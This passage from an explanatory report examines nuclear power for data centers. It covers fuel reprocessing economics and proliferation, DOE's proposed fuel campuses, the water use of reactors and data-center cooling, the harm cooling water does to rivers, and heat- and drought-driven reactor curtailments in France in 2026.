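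Past projects give some reason for this caution. The American plant that closed in 1972, at West Valley in New York, processed about 640 tons of fuel in six years. Its cleanup is estimated to cost $4.5 billion, or about $7 million per ton of fuel processed. Britain closed its main plant for this kind of fuel in 2018 because too few customers remained. Japan started building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and had not finished it by 2025.

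Recycling companies see the economics differently. Oklo, which also wants to supply data centers, announced plans in 2025 for a recycling plant in Tennessee that would make fuel for its own fast reactors by the early 2030s. Companies like Oklo emphasize that spent fuel still contains more than 90% of its original energy. Orano, which runs La Hague, says recycling reduces the volume of the most radioactive waste to a fifth and its toxicity to a tenth.

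The energy claim is correct in principle. Splitting 0.8 tons of atoms gives the reference plant its 8 TWh a year, so splitting the other 19.2 tons would give about 24 times as much. But almost all of that extra energy is in uranium-238, which is not scarce. Enriching the plant's fuel also leaves 165 tons of depleted uranium a year, which a fast reactor could use without any need to reprocess it. The valuable part of spent fuel is its plutonium, which could start up fast reactors without new enriched uranium. Orano's figures are less useful for judging a repository, because they leave out the spent MOX and cover only volume and toxicity, not heat or long-term dose.

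The companies have a better case on fuel supply. The committee assumed that uranium and enrichment would stay cheap and that the American reactor fleet would shrink. Since then, the United States has banned most imports of Russian enriched uranium, and companies are reopening reactors. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, reviewed several cost studies and found that their results depended heavily on their assumptions. At an illustrative price of $2,000 a kilogram, reprocessing would cost the reference plant $40 million a year, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour. A technology company could afford that, but someone would first have to build the reprocessing plant and accept the risk that it might never work well.

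Even a successful recycling industry would take a long time to reduce the American stock of spent fuel. The country would need almost two plants running at La Hague's present rate just to keep up with the 2,000 tons that existing reactors discharge each year. Another such plant would take 86 years to process the 95,000 tons already in storage.

### Plutonium and weapons

The main objection to reprocessing is that it separates out plutonium that someone could use in a bomb. An intact spent fuel assembly is very hard to steal because it weighs more than half a ton and gives off deadly radiation, but plutonium oxide is a powder that a person could carry away in small containers. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, so the reference plant's 200 kilograms a year would be enough for 25.

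India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium it had separated using foreign technology. Two years later President Gerald Ford suspended commercial reprocessing, partly to discourage other countries from starting. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then the industry had little reason to resume reprocessing.

Supporters answer that inspectors watch these plants closely and that nobody is known to have diverted plutonium from La Hague. American restraint also did not stop France, Britain, Japan or Russia from reprocessing. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so a recycling plant in Tennessee would not give it a new capability.

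These are good points, but they do not address the problem of measurement. La Hague handles roughly 11 tons of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, which is about the international standard for such plants, the uncertainty is 110 kilograms, or almost 14 weapons' worth. Inspectors have to rely on cameras, seals and constant presence to cover the gap. Countries have also separated plutonium faster than they have used it, and civilian stocks reached about 355 tons by 2021, according to figures the National Academies collected.

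Companies that favor the electrochemical method argue that it avoids the danger because it never isolates pure plutonium. The mixture it produces would be less attractive to thieves, but this is a weaker safeguard against a government, which could purify the mixture in a separate facility. The mixture is also much less radioactive than the original spent fuel. So the objection applies less to one well-guarded American plant than to the spread of the technology to countries without nuclear weapons, which an American industry might want as customers.

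### DOE's fuel campuses

In January 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which would bring several stages of the fuel cycle together on one site. *Request for Information on Establishment of Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* lists fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing and waste disposition as required functions, and reactors and data centers as optional. DOE suggests that one campus could generate 2 to 5 gigawatts and host several data centers, and it asks states how data-center operators and other users might help pay to manage the waste.

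In return, DOE offers the prospect of up to $50 billion in investment, $10 billion in state and local taxes and nearly 25,000 jobs, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). These are the department's own estimates, and most of the investment would have to come from private companies. DOE may share costs, guarantee loans or promise to buy fuel, but the January request does not commit it to any of these. A host state would help provide land, roads and permits, and share financial responsibility for cleaning up the site and looking after the waste.

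Twenty-six states responded. In July DOE signed memorandums with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. The five states agreed to accept nuclear waste from around the country in exchange for federal help, according to the Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). However, Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) says the memorandums do not firmly commit either side.

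The State of Oklahoma's *Memorandum of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) provides no money and authorizes no facility. A later host agreement has to settle the terms for accepting spent fuel and high-level waste from other states, and it would depend on any new state and federal laws the campus needs. DOE keeps its existing legal duty to dispose of the fuel. Either side could withdraw if they had not completed the host agreement by September 30, 2026, but DOE did not select Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements until December, according to Patel (2026) in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*. Idaho is still negotiating, according to Mullenix (2026) in *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus*.

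DOE is also asking states to host permanent disposal, though none has yet accepted it in a binding agreement. The January request mentions deep repositories and boreholes, and the July announcement includes "final disposition of used nuclear fuel". People in the industry told Bloomberg Government that the department really wants a permanent home for spent fuel, and that the other facilities are incentives (*US Nuclear Pitch to States Complicated by Spent Fuel Storage Ask*, 2026). Oklahoma has gone furthest in public. *An Oklahoma Solution to a National Challenge*, a presentation by state energy secretary Starling, proposes 1,050 megawatts of reactors, a recycling plant and deep boreholes for permanent disposal. Tennessee has spoken more cautiously of evaluating "interim and long-term storage".

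Ted Garrish, who heads DOE's nuclear energy office, told senators that the campuses would have to dispose of much less material than Yucca Mountain would have. That is true by weight if the recycling plants work and the recovered uranium does not count as waste. A state that agrees on this basis risks receiving spent fuel years before anyone can recycle it. General Electric built a reprocessing plant at Morris, Illinois, but declared it inoperable in the early 1970s without running it commercially. The plant's pool still holds spent fuel.

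## How much water does a nuclear plant use, and how does that compare with the data center's own use?

A nuclear plant with cooling towers evaporates about 2.5 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour it generates. In 2024 the American data centers of five leading technology companies consumed about half a liter on site for each kilowatt-hour their computers used. A data center on nuclear power can therefore cause about five times as much evaporation at the reactor as at its own site. Some reactors evaporate much less because they return nearly all their water to a river, a lake or the sea, but they have to take in far more.

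Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, including what goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. People often confuse the two when comparing water use, but a power plant can withdraw more than a hundred times as much water as it consumes.

### From waste heat to water

The reference plant's 2 gigawatts of waste heat determine how much cooling water it needs. The exact figure is

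rejected heat = output × (1 − efficiency) ÷ efficiency = 1 GW × 0.67 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 2.03 GW.

With once-through cooling, pumps send water from a river, a lake or the sea through the condenser once and return it warmer. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, so a kilogram that warms by 10°C carries away 41,900 joules. The plant needs

2.03 billion watts ÷ 41,900 joules per kilogram ≈ 48,000 kilograms a second,

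or 48 cubic meters a second. That is about 173 cubic meters per megawatt-hour and 1.4 billion cubic meters a year. If the water could warm by only 5°C, the plant would need twice as much.

With recirculating cooling, the warm water goes to a tower and falls through a current of air. A little of it evaporates, which cools the rest, and pumps return the cooled water to the condenser. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.43 million joules, nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C. If evaporation removed all the heat, the towers would lose

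2.03 billion watts ÷ 2.43 million joules per kilogram ≈ 835 kilograms a second,

or 3 cubic meters per megawatt-hour. In practice, around a sixth of the heat simply warms the air, and the share is higher in winter. That leaves about 2.5 cubic meters per megawatt-hour, or 20 million a year. (A cubic meter per megawatt-hour is the same as a liter per kilowatt-hour.)

Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some of the water before the minerals clog or corrode the equipment. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, they drain about 0.8 cubic meters per megawatt-hour and withdraw 3.3 in total to replace the drained and evaporated water. That is about a fiftieth of what the plant would withdraw with once-through cooling.

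A more efficient reactor needs less water. At 40% efficiency, which some of the hotter advanced designs could reach, a 1-gigawatt plant would release 1.5 gigawatts of waste heat, and its cooling towers would evaporate about 1.9 cubic meters of water per megawatt-hour.

These estimates agree well with published figures. A 2012 literature review by Macknick and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that reactors with cooling towers consume a median of 2.5 cubic meters of water per megawatt-hour and withdraw a median of 4.2. Once-through reactors withdraw a median of 168. The warm water they return makes the river or lake evaporate faster, which accounts for their median consumption of 1.0.

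The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) now collects monthly water data from individual power plants. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, used these data to estimate that Michigan's nuclear plants consume an average of 2.5 cubic meters of water per megawatt-hour, filling gaps with typical values for the same technology. Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, used the EIA's 2023 data to calculate a figure of 3.1 for the grid region that covers most of the state, about a quarter more than the Michigan estimate.

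### Nuclear and other power sources

The table gives water use in cubic meters per megawatt-hour. The withdrawals are medians from the 2012 review, the averages are for Michigan, and the ranges are for 23 American grid regions.

| Source | Withdrawal with once-through cooling | Average consumption | Regional range of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 168 | 2.5 | 0–3.1 |
| Coal | 138 | 2.0 | 0–2.4 |
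| Natural gas | 43 | 0.7 | 0–3.2 |
| Solar panels | – | 0.1 | – |
| Wind | – | 0 | – |

A coal plant needs somewhat less water than a reactor because part of its waste heat goes up the chimney. The withdrawal figure for gas is for a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. It turns half or more of its heat into electricity and loses much of the rest in the exhaust, so its condenser handles only about a quarter as much heat per megawatt-hour as a reactor's. Some gas plants have no steam turbine and need hardly any water, which lowers the average for gas.

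A reactor that replaces a coal plant with the same kind of cooling therefore changes local water use only slightly, while one built instead of a gas plant or a wind farm increases it. This higher water use is a disadvantage of nuclear power, though a modest one nationally. Twenty reference plants with cooling towers would consume about 400 million cubic meters a year. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, project that all American data centers together will consume about 230 to 420 million cubic meters on site in 2030 if their water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level.

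### What the data center itself uses

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In a typical large data center, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, a second loop carries it to a chiller, and a third takes it outdoors. The outdoor loop often ends at a cooling tower that works like a power plant's. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters of water. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over pipes of warm liquid, like a car radiator. It evaporates no water but usually uses more electricity, because air cools less effectively than evaporation.

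Companies often describe their data centers as having "closed-loop" cooling, but the closed loop that runs past the chips can still pass its heat to a tower that evaporates water. Filling the closed loops takes very little water. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment takes 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, which is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

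On-site cooling accounts for most of a data center's direct water use. Its indirect use is the water power plants need to generate its electricity. Making the chips also takes water. Han and colleagues cite a study that attributed more than 99% of one large technology company's water footprint to its supply chain. But the data on manufacturing are poor, and most studies leave it out.

Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues (2025), in *ThirstyFLOPS*, and Masanet add the direct and indirect parts in the same way:

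liters per kWh of computing = direct use + PUE × water intensity of the electricity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

### A campus on nuclear power

Suppose a campus runs 100 megawatts of computing equipment at 90% of capacity and gets all its electricity from the reference plant with cooling towers. The computing equipment would use 788 million kilowatt-hours a year.

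For evaporative cooling, the example can use figures for the technology company with the highest water use in Han and colleagues' data, which consumed 1.13 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing with a PUE of 1.09. This implies that evaporation removed about 70% of the heat. For dry cooling, assume no direct water use and 10% more electricity, for a PUE of 1.20. In Nevada, a data center that relied mainly on other methods had a PUE 6–10% higher than one of the same company's that relied heavily on evaporation. The totals are

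evaporative: 1.13 + 1.09 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9 liters per kWh

dry: 0 + 1.20 × 2.5 = 3.0 liters per kWh.

With evaporative cooling, the campus consumes 0.9 million cubic meters of water a year on site, and the reactor consumes another 2.1 million to power it. Dry cooling eliminates the on-site use but adds 0.2 million at the reactor, so the total falls by 22%. If dry cooling raised the PUE to about 1.54, the extra evaporation at the reactor would cancel out the saving at the data center.

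If the electricity came from gas plants that consumed 0.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, dry cooling would reduce the total by more than half, from 1.9 liters to 0.8. Dry cooling saves less overall when generating the electricity takes more water.

*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) compares ten cooling systems across eight power sources, though not nuclear. On gas power, it gives 3.1 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for a water-cooled chiller and 1.2 for an air-cooled one. But the paper divides water use by the data center's total electricity use, not by its computing, so the comparison leaves out the extra electricity that air cooling takes and makes air cooling look better than it is.

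The extra electricity may matter less for new AI data centers. Their liquid-cooled chips can tolerate coolant at around 45°C, so a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C, according to Masanet. But Han and colleagues report that air still cools about 20% of the load in liquid-cooled racks, and that some operators of advanced AI sites have reserved large amounts of water for hot days.

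### How cooling choices move water use to power plants

When a data center draws power from a grid, which power plants increase their output to supply it depends on cost and on what is already running. Alston and colleagues modeled this for Michigan by simulating the state's power system hour by hour, with the cheapest available plants running first. They ran the simulation with and without a data center containing 200 megawatts of computing equipment to find the extra generation at each plant. They then multiplied that generation by the plant's rate of water use and assigned the result to the river basin where the plant stands.

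| Cooling system | Electricity per year | Water on site | Water at power plants | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.1 TWh | 6.5 million m³ | 4.5 million m³ | 10.9 million m³ |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.1 TWh | 0.2 million m³ | 5.9 million m³ | 6.1 million m³ |
| Hybrid of outside air and a water-cooled chiller | 2.8 TWh | 3.2 million m³ | 4.0 million m³ | 7.2 million m³ |

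Changing from the water-cooled to the air-cooled chiller reduced total water consumption by 44% but increased water consumption at power plants by 32%. The hybrid system used the least electricity, although in the model it could rely on outside air on only 25% of days because Michigan is often humid. A real operator could use outside air more often by mixing humid air with warm air from the servers.

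The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The researchers chose worst-case efficiencies for midsize data centers, with PUEs of about 1.8 and 2.3 for the two chillers, while the five technology companies averaged 1.11. The water-cooled system's direct water use also looks too high, at 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. Even if all the site's electricity turned into heat and all that heat left by evaporation, the system would consume only about 2.6 liters. The model probably counts some drained water as consumed, which exaggerates the benefit of dry cooling.

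In the model, Michigan's reactors run near full output with or without the data center, so gas plants largely meet the added demand. The same can happen when a data center contracts with an existing reactor. If a new reactor with cooling towers supplied all the electricity instead, the water saving from air cooling would fall from 44% to 27%.

The same researchers modeled three proposed Michigan data centers with a combined maximum demand of 4.6 gigawatts. Together they would consume 124 million cubic meters of water a year, 43% of it at power plants. With the sites close together, as proposed, the share of available water that users consume rose by 6.7 percentage points in the worst-affected basin. Spreading the sites across the state reduced the largest rise to 2.8 points but left total consumption unchanged. One basin with no data center still had a rise of 1.5 points, all from power plants.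 The model divides Michigan's grid into only four zones, so its results show that water use moves between basins but not precisely where.

### Why estimates differ so much

Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data-center water use and showed how far apart their assumptions can put an estimate for the United States in 2030. Multiplying the computing electricity, in billions of kilowatt-hours, by the liters per kilowatt-hour gives

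lowest: 295 × (0.22 + 1.04 × 1.11) ≈ 405 billion liters

highest: 612 × (2.5 + 1.75 × 7.6) ≈ 9,670 billion liters.

The second figure is 24 times the first. Differences in electricity demand account for only a factor of two. The largest difference is in the water intensity of the electricity, which is 1.11 liters per kilowatt-hour in the first and 7.6 in the second. A rate of 7.6 is three times what a reactor with cooling towers consumes, so no ordinary mix of nuclear, coal and gas plants could produce it. It almost certainly includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

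Researchers disagree on how to count reservoir evaporation. If they attribute all of it to electricity, American hydropower consumes 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. If they subtract what the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest equally among the reservoir's uses, the figure is 4.3 liters. Alston and colleagues use zero, because generating more power from an existing dam hardly changes its evaporation. Using zero is reasonable for estimating the effect of added demand, but not for deciding whether to build a dam. Depending on the method, nuclear power can appear to consume more or less water than the average grid.

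The review proposes 14 practices for better estimates, such as stating whether a figure means withdrawal or consumption, explaining how hydropower is treated and using data that match the place and year. Most studies do not follow all of them. Of the studies that included electricity, 85% did not explain how they treated hydropower. One projection to 2030 relied on water intensities that trace back to data from 1995 to 2000.

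Comparisons with everyday uses are often wrong too. An average American home takes in about 522 liters a day for indoor use, so the 20 million cubic meters that the reference plant consumes each year equals the intake of about 105,000 homes. But homes return most of their water through the drains. If they consume 10% of it, the midpoint of the 5–15% range that Han and colleagues cite, the plant consumes as much as about a million homes.

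National averages are especially misleading for nuclear power. A commonly used U.S. average is 2.31 liters per kilowatt-hour. Using plant data, Talukder and colleagues found 0.21 in the Tennessee Valley, 0.52 in Virginia and the Carolinas, and 2.83 in Arizona and New Mexico. The national figure is 11 times the Tennessee Valley figure, but lower than the one for Arizona and New Mexico. Most of the regional difference comes from the type of cooling. At Virginia's figure, the campus in the example would account for 1.7 liters per kilowatt-hour with evaporative cooling and 0.6 with dry cooling.

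The same data show zero water consumption for reactors in California, Florida and New England, because the plants return everything they withdraw. These figures leave out the extra evaporation from the warmed water, which matters little in those three regions, where the reactors are on the coast, but does matter on a river. Consumption figures also don't measure the harm that a large flow of warm water can do to fish.

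### Why a liter does more harm in some places

The harm from using water depends on where and when it evaporates, whereas carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it. A liter that evaporates from a full river in spring may deprive nobody, but the same loss in a dry basin in August may leave less for farmers or fish.

Talukder and colleagues account for this with an index called AWARE-US. For each county and month, it subtracts the water that people and ecosystems need from the water available. The weight for a county is

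weight = water remaining in the US reference case ÷ water remaining in the county.

A county with a tenth as much spare water as the reference gets a weight of 10. The index limits weights to between 0.1 and 100. The reference plant's 20 million cubic meters count as 10 million at a weight of 0.5 and as 1 billion at a weight of 50.

The researchers applied the index to 4,147 American data centers. Nearly 75% were in counties with above-average water stress for at least one month a year, about 30% reached the maximum weight in at least one month, and 12% were under stress all year. For the electricity, the researchers averaged the weights of the counties where each region's power plants are located, weighting each plant by how much electricity it generates, not by how much water it consumes. The average may therefore give too little weight to a plant that consumes a lot of water in a dry county.

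The paper then tested dry cooling in the main data-center markets, which raised the PUE from 1.2 to 1.5. Many markets used less water in total, but in some, water use weighted by scarcity rose because the extra electricity came from plants in drier places.

In the nuclear example, dry cooling saves 1.13 liters at the data center and adds about 0.28 liters at the reactor, so it reduces the scarcity-weighted total unless water is more than four times as scarce near the reactor as near the data center. A company could therefore increase that total by building a dry-cooled campus in a wet region and powering it from a desert reactor that uses cooling towers.

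Weighting water use by local scarcity can also reverse a ranking. Jiang and colleagues compared four supercomputers in Italy, Japan, Illinois and Tennessee. The one in Illinois, Polaris, used the least water per kilowatt-hour but ranked worst once they adjusted for scarcity. That result deserves some caution because Polaris is near Lake Michigan. Indexes of this kind rely on the yearly flow of water into a basin and may understate the water available from a huge lake next to it. They are useful for comparing sites, but they cannot replace a study of the river or aquifer that a plant would use.

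Power plants mostly use untreated water from rivers, lakes or the sea, while most data centers buy treated drinking water from a local utility. Data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for the average user of a public water system, and they need the most water on the hottest days. Han and colleagues found that a data center in Iowa used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average one. The water request for a campus in Wisconsin was 2,600 cubic meters a day, although its expected average use was only about 90.

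A local utility may be unable to supply that peak even where water is plentiful over the year as a whole. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center asked for about 23,000 cubic meters a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". A campus in Indiana has secured 30,000 cubic meters a day, more than a third of what the reference plant's towers would withdraw. It may be unable to run at full capacity until that supply is complete in 2031.

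At such a site, water limits the data center but not the reactor. The operator can often avoid this limit with dry cooling, which uses more electricity. At a planned campus in Louisiana, evaporative cooling is expected to reduce electricity demand by 25–35% at the summer peak. Without evaporative cooling, a data center needs the most power in hot weather, when warm rivers can force some reactors to cut their output.

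## What does the cooling water do to rivers, and when does it force reactors to cut output?

Power plants kill fish, eggs and larvae where they take in cooling water, and they warm the river or sea where they return it. Laws limit the warming, so a river that is already hot can force a reactor to cut its output or stop. A river that is too low can do the same. On the morning of August 12, 2026, heat, drought and a swarm of jellyfish made a fifth of France's nuclear capacity unavailable, a record. But since 2000, warm and low rivers have reduced French reactors' yearly output by an average of only 0.3%.

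### Fish at the intake

With once-through cooling, the reference plant draws in about 48 cubic meters of water a second through screens that keep out debris. Fish that cannot swim against the current get stuck on the screens (impingement). Eggs and larvae are small enough to pass through (entrainment), and many die from the pumps, the heat of the condenser and the chlorine that keeps the pipes clean.

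In 2010 New York's environmental regulator refused a water certificate to Indian Point, a two-reactor plant on the Hudson River, saying the plant killed nearly a billion aquatic organisms a year. The owner, Entergy, replied that nearly all eggs and larvae die young anyway, so the count is a poor measure of how many adult fish the river loses. That is true, but it doesn't show that the fish populations were unharmed. A 2008 study for the environmental group Riverkeeper found that 10 of 13 Hudson species were declining, though other changes in the river, such as invasive mussels, could also explain this. The scientific dispute was still unresolved when Indian Point closed in 2021.

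### Warm water at the outlet

Fresh water can hold about 9.1 milligrams of oxygen per liter at 20°C but only 7.6 at 30°C, and fish need more oxygen as they warm up. Fish can usually swim away from the plume of warm water a reactor releases, but plants and shellfish cannot. In winter some fish gather in the plume, and a sudden reactor shutdown can cool the water quickly enough to kill them.

The best evidence of long-term damage comes from Diablo Canyon on the California coast, where the damage was severe but local. In *Ten years of induced ocean warming causes comprehensive changes in marine benthic communities* (2004), Schiel, Steinbeck and Foster compared the shore near the plant's outlet with unheated shore nearby. Over ten years, water about 3.5°C warmer changed the abundance of 150 species of algae and invertebrates along 2 kilometers of coast. Kelps and red algae that shelter other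 species were among those that changed most.

### Evaporation, chemicals and tritium

With cooling towers, the reference plant returns little heat to the river but evaporates about 0.7 cubic meters of water a second. That would be 0.35% of the flow in a river carrying 200 cubic meters a second, and 3.5% in one carrying 20.

Plants also release small amounts of chlorine compounds, metals and minerals. Pressurized-water reactors release tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself, so filters cannot remove it. A large reactor might release 25 trillion becquerels a year. Mixed into a river of 200 cubic meters a second, that comes to

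25 trillion becquerels ÷ 6.3 trillion liters ≈ 4 becquerels per liter.

The American limit for drinking water is 740. Someone who drank two liters of the river water a day would receive about 0.00005 millisieverts a year, a tiny fraction of natural background radiation. The harm from this dose probably gets more attention for its size than any other harm from cooling water. The dose rises as the river shrinks, because there is less water to dilute the release.

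### American and French rules

In the United States, the Clean Water Act regulates both the cooling water a plant takes in and the water it discharges. State agencies usually issue the permits, which often limit how warm the river may get downstream and how much the plant may heat it. An owner can get a looser limit by showing that a balanced population of fish and other wildlife will survive.

Intake rules depend on the plant's age. Since 2001 a new plant has generally had to take in no more water than cooling towers would need, or show that another method protects fish about as well. New American reactors for data centers will therefore mostly use towers, which take in far less water and kill far fewer fish. A 2014 rule requires large existing plants to reduce how many fish they trap, for example by slowing the water at the screens to 15 centimeters a second. State regulators decide case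 by case what each of these plants must do about eggs and larvae.

France's nuclear regulator sets separate limits for each plant. At Golfech, on the Garonne, the river downstream of the plant may not normally exceed 28°C. Low flow can also prevent a plant from releasing chemical or radioactive waste, according to Euronews' *Heatwave and jellyfish* (2026). The authorities can relax the limits when the grid needs the power.

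### From a temperature limit to a power cut

Suppose the reference plant uses once-through cooling on a river flowing at 200 cubic meters a second, with a limit of 28°C downstream. At full power it releases 2.03 gigawatts of heat. Warming one cubic meter of water a second by 1°C takes 4.19 megawatts, so once the warm water has mixed in, the river's temperature rises by

2,030 MW ÷ (4.19 × 200) ≈ 2.4°C.

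The plant can run at full power until the water upstream reaches 25.6°C. Above that, the operator has to reduce the heat, and the electricity falls with it. At 33% efficiency, the most the plant can generate is

4.19 × flow × (28 − upstream temperature) × 0.33 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 2.06 MW × flow × degrees of headroom.

| Upstream temperature | Maximum output at 200 m³/s | Maximum output at 100 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
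| 24°C | 1,000 MW | 830 MW |
| 25.5°C | 1,000 MW | 520 MW |
| 26.5°C | 620 MW | 310 MW |
| 27.5°C | 210 MW | 100 MW |
| 28°C | 0 | 0 |

If the river warms from 26.5°C to 27.5°C, the plant has to cut its output by 410 megawatts. In practice the plant would stop running before it reached the lowest of these outputs, because even French reactors, which are unusually flexible, rarely run below about 20% of full power. Low flow forces larger cuts, because the same heat warms a smaller volume of water more.

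Cooling towers nearly eliminate this problem. The reference plant's towers return about 0.2 cubic meters of water a second. If that water is 10°C warmer than the river, it warms the river in the example by only 0.01°C. But if the river is already at its temperature limit, the plant may not be allowed to add any heat, even though stopping it would do very little for the fish. Golfech has towers and still had to stop a reactor in 2026.

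### France in the summer of 2026

From May onward, heat waves and a lack of rain left many French rivers warm and low. In June, three reactors stopped and five reduced output. *Warming Europe complicates France's bet on nuclear power* (Leali and Camut, 2026) reports that this cut power production by 8.7% just as air conditioners raised demand. By mid-July, none of that summer's shutdowns had caused a blackout.

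More reactors stopped in July. On July 12 three were off and eight were running at reduced power, according to CP24's *France heatwave 2026* (2026). The three were Golfech 2, Bugey 3 on the Rhône and Chooz 2 on the Meuse, which together make up 3.65 gigawatts, or about 6% of the fleet's capacity (Nuclear Engineering International). On July 11 the economy ministry had suspended the Rhône temperature limit at Bugey until July 20 to protect the grid. The state-owned operator EDF said when it presented its half-year results that, at the worst point of the heat wave, three reactors were off and nine were running at reduced power.

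Chooz 2 stopped on July 11 because of an agreement with Belgium that requires France to leave at least 22 cubic meters a second in the Meuse, according to EDF's *2026 Half-year results* (2026). Early reports had blamed heat for all three July stops. Both reactors at Chooz use cooling towers, which protect the river from heat by evaporating water, so they don't help when the river is low. At full power, the towers would evaporate about 2 cubic meters a second, or 9% of the flow owed to Belgium, if they used water at the reference plant's rate.

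Chooz 1 stopped on August 1 under the same agreement. EDF also stopped a reactor at Cattenom that weekend as a precaution, because the Moselle was falling (24matins' *Sécheresse : EDF stoppe trois réacteurs pour ménager les fleuves* (2026)). Heat separately reduced output at Bugey 3, Tricastin 4 and Saint-Alban, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fransa'da aşırı sıcaklıklar nedeniyle 3 nükleer reaktör faaliyetini durdurdu*. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : le parc français bat son record de puissance indisponible* (2026) reported that by August 11, France had lost more nuclear capacity to heat and drought than ever before.

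Then several tons of jellyfish blocked the seawater intakes at Gravelines, on the North Sea coast. Between 9:45 and 10:00 on August 12, the combined loss reached about 12.4 gigawatts, or 20.4% of capacity, based on records that go back to 2015. It affected 13 of France's 57 reactors. The table sorts Euronews' list of reactors by cause, using the reasons EDF and press reports gave earlier in the summer.

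| Cause | Stopped | Capacity of stopped reactors | Running at reduced power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow | Chooz 1 and 2, Cattenom 1 | 4.2 GW | – |
| Heat | Bugey 3, Golfech 2 | 2.2 GW | Saint-Alban 2, Tricastin 1 and 4 |
| Jellyfish | Gravelines 2, 3 and 4 | 2.7 GW | Gravelines 1 and 6 |

The stopped reactors account for 9.1 gigawatts of the loss, and the reduced ones presumably for the other 3.3. The five affected reactors at Gravelines have a combined capacity of only about 4.5 gigawatts, so Lrytas' *Prancūzijos atominėje elektrinėje užfiksuotas rekordinis deficitas* (2026) must be wrong to attribute most of the loss to that plant. Low flow stopped almost twice as much capacity as heat did, although most headlines were about the heat.

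The record was brief. Two of the Gravelines reactors returned to full power around 10:00, and EDF expected to reconnect a third that night. Chooz 2, however, had been off for a month.

European reactors outside France also shut down or ran at reduced output, according to *Europe’s heatwave strains nuclear output* (Tracey, 2026). Low water in the Danube reduced electricity generation in Austria, Hungary and Romania. Austria has no nuclear power, so its losses were presumably in hydropower.

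### A small share of the year, a large share of a day

EDF says that heat and drought reduced its nuclear output by 1 TWh in June, when its reactors produced 33 TWh, and by about 2 TWh in July. It expects to generate 350 to 370 TWh in 2026, so it lost about 0.8% of the year's output in those two months. Even if August's loss were twice July's, the summer total would be 7 TWh, or about 2%. That would still be more than six times the long-run average loss of 0.3%, and Laconde (2026), in *Indisponibilités climatiques*, calls the year unprecedented.

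The yearly share of output lost shows how much money and low-carbon electricity the operator loses, and 2% is tolerable. But the grid needs enough other capacity to cover the loss at the worst moment. A breakdown usually affects one reactor, while a heat wave affects many at once and also raises demand. RTE (2026), the French grid operator, put the usual weekly peak in demand that summer at about 51 gigawatts, rising to nearly 60 during heat waves.

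France coped easily because its demand peaks in winter, when people heat their homes with electricity, so it has plenty of spare capacity in summer. EDF says it still had an average of 10 gigawatts available to export each day. A country whose demand peaks in summer would have had more trouble with the same losses.

### American reactors and a warmer climate

Electricity demand in most of the United States peaks in summer, and some reactors there have had to cut output because river water was too warm. In 2010 the Tennessee River reached Alabama's limit of 90°F (32°C) at Browns Ferry, a three-reactor plant. The Tennessee Valley Authority ran the plant at about half power for five weeks and spent more than $50 million on replacement electricity. At 3.3 gigawatts, the plant would have lost about 1.4 TWh, or 5% of a normal year's output. Browns Ferry has cooling towers for hot days, but they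 were not enough, and the authority has since added more.

Safety rules can also stop a reactor. Millstone, in Connecticut, takes water from Long Island Sound for both its condensers and its emergency systems. In August 2012 the Sound warmed past the 75°F (24°C) limit in Unit 2's license, and the reactor shut down for about 12 days. The NRC later raised the limit to 80°F after reviewing the plant's safety margins. By contrast, EDF says that the French reactors that cut output could have run safely in the heat, and that their limits protect aquatic life.

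Warming will make such cuts more common, but estimates vary widely. *Vulnerability of US and European electricity supply to climate change* (van Vliet et al., 2012) modeled river flow and temperature at coal and nuclear plants and projected that the plants' usable summer capacity would fall by 4–16% in the United States and 6–19% in Europe by 2031–2060. *Increase in frequency of nuclear power outages due to changing climate* (Ahmad, 2021) used records of past outages and projected that the world's reactors would lose 0.8–1.4% of their yearly output in 2046–2065. That figure includes losses from storms as well as heat and drought.

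The two results are compatible, since one covers only the summer and the other the whole year. Both are based on the plants staying much as they are. Owners will probably replace or adapt the most exposed ones, so the projections are better read as estimates of what would happen if they did not.

### Data centers in the same heat

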